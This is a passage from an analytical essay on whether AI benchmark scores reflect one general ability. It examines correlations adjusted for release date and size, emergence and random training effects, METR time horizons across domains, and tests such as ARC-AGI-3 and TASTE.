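The objection therefore refutes the claim that one ability explains everything, but not the claim that a few abilities explain most of the differences between models. The second claim still leaves some room for narrow AI, because θ*_f* in Ruan and colleagues' formula has a separate entry for each ability. A family of models can therefore turn compute into programming skill efficiently and into common sense inefficiently. DeepSeek-Coder, one of the models to which they fitted their three components, is much more specialised than Llama 2.

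## Is the general factor an ability, or an effect of size, date and training choices?

The general factor is at least partly an effect of size, date and training choices. Correlations between benchmarks shrink when researchers adjust for a model's size or release date, though they usually stay well above zero. The remaining correlation could come from an ability that many tasks share or from developers improving everything at once, and it is hard to tell which from a table of scores.

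### How progress makes separate skills correlate

Suppose that AI companies improve law and coding through completely separate work, and both skills happen to improve at the same steady pace. A model's level in each skill is the progress up to its release date plus some noise. The noise has a variance of 1 and is independent for the two skills. Their correlation across models is

variance of progress / (variance of progress + 1)

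If the models come from a four-year period, progress might have a variance of 4, which gives a correlation of 4 / 5 = 0.8. Among models from a single year, the variance of progress would be 0.25, and the correlation would be 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Neither skill contributes to the other in either case. With ten such skills, the first principal component would explain 82% of the variance over four years but 28% within one year.

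Researchers can remove a trend like this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing what is left. For two benchmarks A and B,

covariance left = covariance − slope of A × slope of B × variance of release dates

In the example, each skill improves by √3 units a year, and release dates spread evenly over four years have a variance of 4/3. Subtracting the covariance due to release date leaves 4 − 3 × 4/3 = 0, so the correlation disappears.

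In published benchmark scores, the general factor shrinks but doesn't disappear when the effect of release date is removed. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After Krakauer removed the release-date trend, the first component still explained 77%, and the average correlation fell only from about 0.87 to 0.71.

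So time alone doesn't explain why these scores move together. But the missing 13 points may still reflect a real shared ability. If all tasks depended on one ability, that ability would have improved from year to year, and removing the trend would have removed much of its effect on the scores.

### Does the general factor weaken among stronger models?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then declined. Krakauer left out the science benchmark, which gave enough data to analyse four periods separately.

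| Release period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Krakauer's explanation is that companies had all followed the same approach of bigger networks and more data, and then began to specialise.

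The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains a little over 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a statistical test and treats the result as suggestive.

The best models were also approaching the highest achievable scores on some of the benchmarks. For example, Krakauer's fitted curve for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, levels off at 94%. Near that ceiling, models' scores differ almost entirely by chance. Correlations between benchmarks then fall, as they do in any sample of similar models, even if the benchmarks still measure the same ability.

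The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, and the five-benchmark data show a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period, so the fall may be real. But when Krakauer added models one at a time and kept the earlier ones in the sample, the first component of scores on four benchmarks always explained at least 90% of the variance.

Krakauer interprets the correlations that remain after removing the first component as another sign of specialisation, with models gaining one ability at the expense of another. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. However, arithmetic alone would produce this average. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation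 to be about −1/4. The most negative correlation, −0.80, is between school mathematics and graduate science, but the same two benchmarks correlate at +0.47 when only the time trend is removed.

Psychologists have argued for a century about a similar decline in people. Spearman found that mental tests correlated at 0.78 on average in a group with low ability but at only 0.47 in a group with normal ability. This became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One proposed explanation is that hard problems require a mixture of specialised skills, so general ability matters less for people who can attempt them. Arthur Jensen objected that more able groups tend to vary less in ability, which by itself lowers the correlations.

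Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, tested the law on AI programs. The first test used 23 programs from a 2015 competition in playing unfamiliar video games, and 245 tasks, made up of five levels from each of 49 games. The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, so success at one task hardly predicted success at another. Hernández-Orallo ranked the programs by ability and compared overlapping groups, from the weakest to the strongest. The correlations showed no clear trend with ability. They mostly rose and fell with how much the programs in each group differed in ability, as would be expected if Jensen's objection is right.

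An experiment in the same paper shows how a positive manifold can arise from scoring. Hernández-Orallo generated 400 random programs that moved along a ring of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and could change the cells they visited. Each of the 256 tasks had a different rule for updating the ring, but in all of them a program earned more when it had 1s around it. The average correlation between tasks was 0.125, even though the programs were random, because a program that kept writing 1s did well under many of the rules. When Hernández-Orallo rewarded 0s instead in half of the tasks and let the programs see their rewards, the average correlation fell to 0.004.

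These programs are far simpler than language models, so the law might still hold for language models. But Jensen's objection applies to Krakauer's later periods, when the models were probably closer together in ability. The reversed rewards also suggest checking whether answer formatting adds to the correlations between language model benchmarks, since many of them reward a model for putting its answer in the required format.

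### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham analysed a larger set of benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight. Models score high on the second component, "Claudiness", when they are strong on agent tasks relative to vision and mathematics. This component was barely larger than random data would produce. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

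Burnham describes two worlds that could produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

The deep and contingent worlds produce almost the same table of scores. Suppose one company spends twice as much on training as another. In both worlds, its model does better at law, coding and mathematics. In the deep world, this is because the extra money raises the one ability, and in the contingent world, it is because the company divides the extra money among all three. The scores differ only when a company spends unevenly. If it puts all the extra money into coding, its mathematics scores should also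 rise in the deep world, but not in the contingent world.

Burnham therefore considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if improving one capability improved all the others. But Burnham points out that they might spend this much even if training on such data generalises very well.

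If the second component is real, it rules out the strictest version of the deep world, because one ability can't put Claude ahead on some tasks and behind on others. It doesn't show that the abilities are independent, since coding and mathematics might share most of what they need even if a company can favour one of them. The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened patterns already in the data.

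Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for. Scores on this test should follow the general factor in the deep world but not in the contingent world. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which biases any collection of unusual tests.

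### Practising for the test

Developers can raise many scores at once by preparing their models for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It includes any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, such as adding exam-style questions to the data. It is different from leaking the actual test questions, and they don't regard it as misconduct.

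This kind of practice can raise or lower the correlations between benchmarks. If new models have practised for every popular benchmark and old models for none, all the scores will rise together even if nothing else has improved. But if one company has its models practise for law exams and another for programming tests, the correlation between law and programming scores will fall.

There is good evidence that newer models have had more practice for the test. On MMLU, they seemed to get better results than older models from the same amount of training compute. When researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gave every model the same practice before testing it, the difference disappeared, and new and old models followed the same scaling law. Some of the apparent progress over time is therefore familiarity with the test.

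Yet giving every model the same practice makes benchmarks agree more. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 language models. On average, two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order. Training every model on each benchmark's practice questions before giving it that benchmark's test raised this to 88%. These figures correspond to an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 and 0.76, where τ is the share of pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

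So unequal practice, on balance, made the benchmarks agree less than they otherwise would have. This is strong evidence that training for tests did not create most of the general factor, at least among these models. It is weaker evidence for a shared ability, because a bigger model may learn more from the same practice questions. After equal practice, models that were better at predicting text tended to do better on the benchmarks, which fits either explanation.

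*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets a similar result without a set of practice questions. Each model trains on one example and then practises on the test itself. The models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA became more alike. Both benchmarks test mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether rankings would also become more alike across different subjects.

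### Shared data and shared ancestors

Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, which Krakauer lists as a possible source of correlation. Correlations across models come from differences between them, so differences in the amount or quality of data can produce one, but data that every model shares can't. A company with a cleaner copy of the web has better text about law, chemistry and programming, so its model may do better at all three, even if none of these skills depends on the others.

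Many public models also descend from the same few base models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models on ten benchmarks, holding their capability fixed, and links differences in how models generate text to how often they fail together. Closely related models are therefore likely to share particular mistakes as well as a general level of skill.

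Counting near-identical models separately mostly affects how certain we can be about a correlation. Suppose a table has 60 rows, with six nearly identical versions of each of ten base models. If all 60 were independent, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation beyond ±0.25 only 5% of the time. With ten independent models, that threshold is ±0.63. Someone who treats all 60 rows as independent could easily mistake a chance correlation among ten models for a firm result.

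### Rival explanations from human psychology

Psychologists disagree about why people's test scores correlate. Spearman regarded the general factor as a common cause, which he compared to mental energy. If language models' scores had a similar common cause, it would be hard to improve one ability without improving the rest.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a common cause. In his account, the mind has a very large number of small elements, and each test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 independent elements and each test score is the sum of 80 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 64 elements on average, so they correlate at about 64 / 80 = 0.8. If each test uses only 20, they share about 4 and correlate at about 0.2. For a language model, the elements might be facts, patterns of reasoning and programming techniques.

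Narrow AI looks more feasible under Thomson's account than under Spearman's, because two tasks that share few elements could be separable even if both correlate strongly with a general factor. The common prerequisites in the earlier table of mechanisms are a simple case of Thomson's account, in which tasks share one large element instead of many small ones.

A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other to grow. Reading expands a child's vocabulary, for example, and a bigger vocabulary makes reading easier. Suppose that two skills start out unrelated, with equal variance, and each then gains half of the other's starting level. Their correlation becomes

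2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8

Under mutualism, the general factor is a result of development and doesn't cause it. A developer could still expect training on one skill to improve another, so mutualism would weaken the case for narrow AI even without a single underlying ability.

All these accounts can produce a correlation of 0.8, and so can the separate skills in the time-trend example. So a large first component doesn't favor Spearman's explanation over the others. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that we can measure how broadly an AI model performs without assuming an underlying intelligence. Its example is three engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who assumes a single athletic ability fails, because the three sports make incompatible demands. The example assumes this incompatibility, so it can't show that real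 tasks conflict. But the paper is right that a single intelligence is an extra claim, which good scores on many tasks don't establish.

### Holding size, date and developer fixed

Several studies have adjusted for size or date and found that a good deal of the correlation survives.

| Adjusted for | Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Kearns | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
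| Size | Hou and colleagues | First component | 39% | 27% |
| Date | Krakauer | First component | 90% | 77% |
| Date | Zhu | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Zhu (2026) made the most careful of the date adjustments in *One Capability or Many?*, fixing the hypotheses before looking at the data. Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard on which one company, Artificial Analysis, had tested all the models in the same way. It had scores on all 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and release date explained about half the variance in the first factor. After Zhu adjusted for date, one factor still stood out clearly from random data.

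The estimated drop was 14.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

Zhu also adjusted for date and training compute together, using the 58 models with known compute. Adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests this is because later models are also larger, so the two adjustments overlap. Overlap could explain why adjusting for compute as well would add little to the drop, but not why it made the drop smaller.

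Zhu's result may be due to the measure used, which is the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. That share can stay high while the common variance shrinks. If the first factor fell from 6 units to 3 and the other factors from 2 to 1, the share would stay at 75%, although the common variance had halved. The result is therefore not good evidence that compute has little to do with the correlations.

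A model's scores on other benchmarks can predict its performance better than its release date and scale do. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling banking requests. Release date and scale explained 46% of the variance, while a model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77%. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) looked only at recent models, 44 in all, for which date should matter less. Scores on other benchmarks ranked 83% of the pairs of models correctly.

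A model's other scores therefore contain a lot of information that its release date does not. But some of that information is probably about size, because a company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at nearly everything. Removing the effect of date leaves this difference in the data, just as removing the effect of size leaves differences in date.

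Adding size to the example of law and coding shows how much this could matter. In this version, progress over time has a variance of 4, the effect of size has a variance of 2, the noise in each skill still has a variance of 1, and date and size are unrelated. The skills then correlate at 6 / 7 = 0.86. Adjusting for date alone lowers this to 2 / 3 = 0.67, adjusting for size alone lowers it to 4 / 5 = 0.8, and adjusting for both lowers it to 0. The fall from 0.86 to 0.67 is similar to Krakauer's fall from 0.87 to 0.71, although the skills in the example share no ability.

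Nobody appears to have measured the correlations between many benchmarks while holding compute, date and developer fixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of all three for downloadable models, but only on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The scores come from a public leaderboard that includes other benchmarks, and the researchers collected the amounts of training data by hand. Someone could repeat the analysis for each benchmark and correlate the variation in scores that the three factors don't explain. This would leave out reasoning models, because nobody has published enough about the compute they use while answering.

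Other useful checks are missing. Zhu predicted each of the four work benchmarks from a set that included the other three, but did not try leaving out all four at once. Zhu also assumed that scores rise in a straight line over time, although an S-curve fitted the first factor slightly better. Nobody seems to have both given models equal practice and adjusted for compute, which would show whether the agreement Zhang and colleagues found is mainly an effect of size.

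If a strong correlation remained after all of these checks, explanations based on size, date and developer would become much less plausible. The correlation could still come from something the adjustments miss, such as one project having cleaner data than another at the same company. To rule that out, researchers would have to choose the training data themselves, for example by training many models with the same compute and randomly varying the amount of law, code and mathematics in each model's data. In the contingent world, more code would leave less room for law, so the two skills should correlate negatively. In the deep world, a mixture that improved one skill should also improve the other.

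## Do different abilities appear at the same point as models grow?

Different abilities usually appear at different points as models grow. Language models learn many simple skills in a similar order, but the timing depends partly on luck. AI has often improved at similar rates across fields but reached the same level at different times. In 2025, for example, its ability to operate a computer was about two years behind its ability to program.

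### Sudden jumps and scoring rules

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected tasks on which models did little better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then improved abruptly. That size varied a lot from task to task, so even this early list gave little support to the idea that abilities emerge together.

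Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring rules create many of the jumps. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 50% of digits right scores 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The score rises to 33% at 80% per digit and 77% at 95%, so steady progress on single digits can look like a sudden jump in ability.

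Scoring rules can also make abilities that improve together seem to emerge at different times. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model with 95% accuracy per digit scores 77% on five-digit answers but 36% on twenty-digit ones.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on each task. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. This happened even under smoother scoring rules, so the choice of scoring rule doesn't explain every jump in performance. If loss determines what a model can do, two abilities emerge together only when their thresholds are close.

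### Luck in training

Models with the same size and training data can differ in their abilities. A network starts training with random numbers, which are determined by a setting called a seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

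The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump just because the next network happened to fall in the other cluster. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

They found something similar in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They made 80 copies, reset the final layers to random numbers and retrained the copies on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 5% of the data was exam questions, most copies scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some copies stayed near 0% while others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. With the same data, every copy of a model three times as large scored at least about 25%. Much of this jump comes from learning how to answer rather than learning the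 subjects in the exam.

Luck also affects when a model learns something during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of the Pythia model, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, while some runs at the smaller sizes never did. Larger models learned it faster on average, but runs of the same size learned it at very different times.

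The ability appeared when the network learned which earlier words to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these attention patterns into a version of the network from just before the ability appeared, that version could do the task, so learning the patterns had been the bottleneck.

Random timing can make it less likely that abilities arrive together in any one model. Suppose that at a given model size, each of two abilities appears in half of all training runs. If they appear independently, about half of the runs will have exactly one of them. If they always appear in the same runs, none will. Researchers could find out which is true by testing for many abilities in the same set of runs.

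### A similar order in different models

Despite this randomness, models learn many skills in roughly the same order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks at about 20 points during each model's training. They counted a task as learned when accuracy passed 80%.

Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Models learned to copy text first. Next they learned to do simple operations on letters, find facts in a passage and work out what pronouns refer to, followed by logic and simple world knowledge. They learned arithmetic with several steps late. Two models trained on very different data, one mostly on code and the other mostly on ordinary text, had a correlation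 of 0.87.

Some of this agreement is about which tasks are too hard, because all the tasks that a model never learned tied for last place. The average correlation also fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues changed the definition of learning, counting a task as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score. The fixed 80% threshold is more useful for safety, because a weak model's best score may be too low to matter.

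Some of the tasks combine simpler ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming the "-ing" word and putting it in capitals. Forming "running" reduces to this combined task, since one can do the combined task and convert the answer to lower case. Under a reduction argument, the simpler ability should therefore appear no later than the combined one.

Liu and colleagues found that the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. All three involved picking out a first letter, perhaps because the separate first-letter test used whole sentences while the combined tests used single words. The results mostly fit the reduction argument, but they would also fit if models need the parts before they can combine them.

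Liu and colleagues could also predict how accuracy on a combined task would rise during training from the learning curves of tasks that the network represents in a similar way, without testing the combined task. On average, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This supports the idea that shared representations make abilities improve together, at least for closely related tasks.

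The order is much less stable when tasks are equally hard. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained networks with different random seeds to produce 16 outputs, each of which depended on three of the 16 inputs in the same way. Learning one output didn't help with learning any other. The networks learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. The stable order in Liu and colleagues' tasks therefore probably comes from differences between the tasks, such as how hard they are, how common they are in the training data, or which other skills they need.

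### Skills that wait for prerequisites

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) describes a mathematical model in which advanced skills can appear only after simpler ones.

- A language model learns concepts from texts. It can learn a new concept from a text if it already knows all the other concepts there.
- Concepts make skills possible, and skills come in levels. To acquire a skill above the lowest level, the language model needs several particular skills from the level below and at least one concept related to the new skill.
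- Two skills at the same level become linked if the training texts combine them often enough. The language model can then combine any skills that a chain of links connects.

Suppose each skill needs three skills from the level below. If we ignore the need for concepts and treat the prerequisites as independent, the share of skills a model has at each level is the cube of its share at the level below.

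| Skills acquired at the lowest level | At the next level | At the level above that |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 73% | 39% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% |

The higher levels stay almost empty for a long time and then fill up quickly. Links between skills add to this effect. In a large random network with fewer than one link per skill on average, the biggest connected group contains a tiny share of the skills. With 1.5 links per skill it contains 58%, and with four it contains 98%. If a task needs five randomly chosen skills and all five must be in this group, it would be possible 7% of the time with 1.5 links per skill (0.58⁵) and 90% of the time with four.

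Nayak and Varshney's model predicts several jumps with plateaus between them, because tasks need skills from different levels. Abilities that depend on skills from the same level should appear at about the same time, and more advanced ones should appear later. But the model treats skills abstractly, so we can't use it to determine whether hacking and biology are on the same level.

Skills can also arrive one after another without any prerequisites. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied independent skills that differ only in how often they occur in the training data. In their model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, and the frequency of the *k*th most common skill is proportional to

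1 / *k*^(α + 1)

Nam and colleagues used α = 0.6 in one experiment. At that value, the second skill takes about 3 times (2^1.6) as long to learn as the first, and the fifth takes about 13 times as long. After adjusting one number to fit the first skill, they correctly predicted when a small neural network would learn the other four.

A stable order is therefore weak evidence that some skills are prerequisites for others, since models may just learn common skills first. Frequency could also explain why models learn combined tasks late, because "running" is much more common than "RUNNING" in ordinary text.

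### Time horizons in different fields

Experiments on the order of learning use small models and simple tasks. For the strongest models, the best evidence on timing comes from METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR assumes that

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(time horizon / length of task))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before and β measures how much harder longer tasks are. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6. A model with a time horizon of 100 minutes would therefore complete 80% of 20-minute tasks.

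METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine benchmarks. On software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled about as fast. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

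Models' hacking ability seems to be improving at nearly the same rate as their programming ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares this with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's hacking trend predicted. This comparison matters for plans to build a model that programs well but can't hack. However, METR's software tasks include some cybersecurity, which makes the two trends more alike.

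By May 2026 the best models were so capable that METR considered its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR then published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete software tasks that take a person about a week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

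The update also included tasks that require judgement, where the models did worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Similar growth and different arrival times

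Two abilities can grow at the same rate for years without ever arriving together. If both time horizons double at the same rate, the weaker ability reaches any given level after a delay of

delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the time horizons)

With a doubling time of four months and a ratio of 50, the delay is 4 × log₂ 50 ≈ 23 months. This matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. The delay stays the same as long as both abilities keep doubling every four months.

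When two abilities grow at different rates, the ratio between them changes. Over five years, an ability that doubles every four months doubles 15 times, while one that doubles every 20 months doubles three times, so the ratio between them would grow about 4,000-fold.

METR's estimates of growth rates are more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the software data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error is far too small to explain a 40-fold gap.

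However, the figures for computer use are less certain than for software. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed β was 0.6. If a model completes 20% of tasks that all take two minutes, its time horizon is 24 seconds with β = 0.6 but only five seconds with β = 0.3. In OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks affected 75% of the failures. A better tool for clicking might therefore have revealed much more ability, but inaccurate clicking wouldn't explain the low scores on the other benchmark, WebArena, where models can read the page as text.

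Equal growth in time horizons may not mean equal progress either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found, across 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of computer use, where time horizons were a few minutes at most in 2025, it could catch up quickly for a while.

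The current gap in computer use is unclear. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still relies on METR's figures from 2025. All these trends also track progress over calendar time, during which developers changed their training methods and data as well as the size of their models. The order in which companies achieved these abilities may therefore differ from the order in which they would appear if a company only made its models bigger.

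### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* shows more broadly how unevenly abilities develop. It scores models on ten abilities drawn from research on human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
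| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The total more than doubled, but three of the ten scores didn't change. Reasoning went from 0 to 7 while long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, stayed at 0. If all ten scores depended on one underlying ability, we would expect nearly all of them to improve at least a little.

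Some of these differences come from how companies build the systems. GPT-4 couldn't take sound as input, so its score for hearing reflects that missing input more than its intelligence. A model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training, which makes it hard to store new memories. A developer could give the model a place to save notes, and it might then do better. Both models are now old, so the table is better evidence of how unevenly abilities arrived than of what AI lacks today.

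### ARC-AGI-3 and TASTE

Two tests from 2026 show how differently abilities can develop over a few months. ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive reasoning test in which the player has to work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. When it launched in March, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% with the standard set-up.

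The ability to judge safety research shows no such leap. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which was better in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two of them scored near chance, and Astra scored below chance.

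These results show no sign of progress on TASTE while ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost nothing to at least 70%. They don't show that models got worse at judging research, because a model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, and even the best result in August was only just above that range.

The difference may be that success in ARC-AGI-3 is easy to check. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a rule Wei proposed in 2025 that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Developers can automatically reward a model for solving an environment or passing a software test, but this is harder for choosing a good research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was right. METR's findings on judgement also fit this explanation. If this explanation is correct, the order in which abilities appear depends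 partly on what developers can check, as well as on how the abilities depend on one another.

### Does AI ability lie on one line?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single line from narrow AI to human level and then to superintelligence, though people often picture AI as moving along one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. A system can be good at achieving some goals and bad at others, and there is no objective way to decide how much each goal should count.

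Suppose one model scores 90 on mathematics and 30 on judging research, and a second scores 60 and 50. With equal weights, the first model has the higher average, 60 to 55. If judging research counts double, the second model has the higher average, 53 to 50. Neither of these weightings is the correct one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain what they call "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, without ever passing through a stage of humanlike abilities. We therefore can't conclude from a silly mistake that a system lacks general intelligence, or from a high IQ score that it has broad abilities.

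Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works best for comparing AI with people, because their strengths are very different. Among language models, the choice of weights matters less, because a model that is ahead on one benchmark is usually ahead on others. It matters more if the decline Krakauer reported in the first component is real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a lot of information only to the extent that abilities correlate weakly.

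AI went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of it within eight months, but it is risky to infer from tests like this that gaps between abilities are temporary. METR points out that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through training, and that researchers may choose to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. Gaps in abilities that are hard to test may last longer, and fewer benchmarks would reveal them.

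Even if one ability always followed another within months, a developer could stop in between, with a model that had the first but not the second. But if they later wanted a better model, making the whole model stronger would soon bring the unwanted ability as well.

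## Does training a model on one ability improve others?

Training a model on one ability often improves others, but it can also leave them unchanged or make them worse. The outcome depends on the abilities involved, the starting model and the training method.

Experiments can show whether training a model on one ability improves others, but a table of scores cannot. Suppose researchers make two copies of a model, train one on mathematics and test both on coding. The copies have the same size, developer and original data, so none of these can explain a difference in their coding scores. If the total amount of training is fixed, though, adding mathematics means leaving something else out, which might explain the difference. The trained copy may also have learned to give answers in the form that tests expect, without getting better at coding.

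### Code in pretraining

Many researchers have believed that training on computer code makes language models better at reasoning in general. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a model trained on text and code beat a text-only model five times its size on most reasoning tasks. However, it had also read about 42 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 26.5 billion for the text-only model, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*

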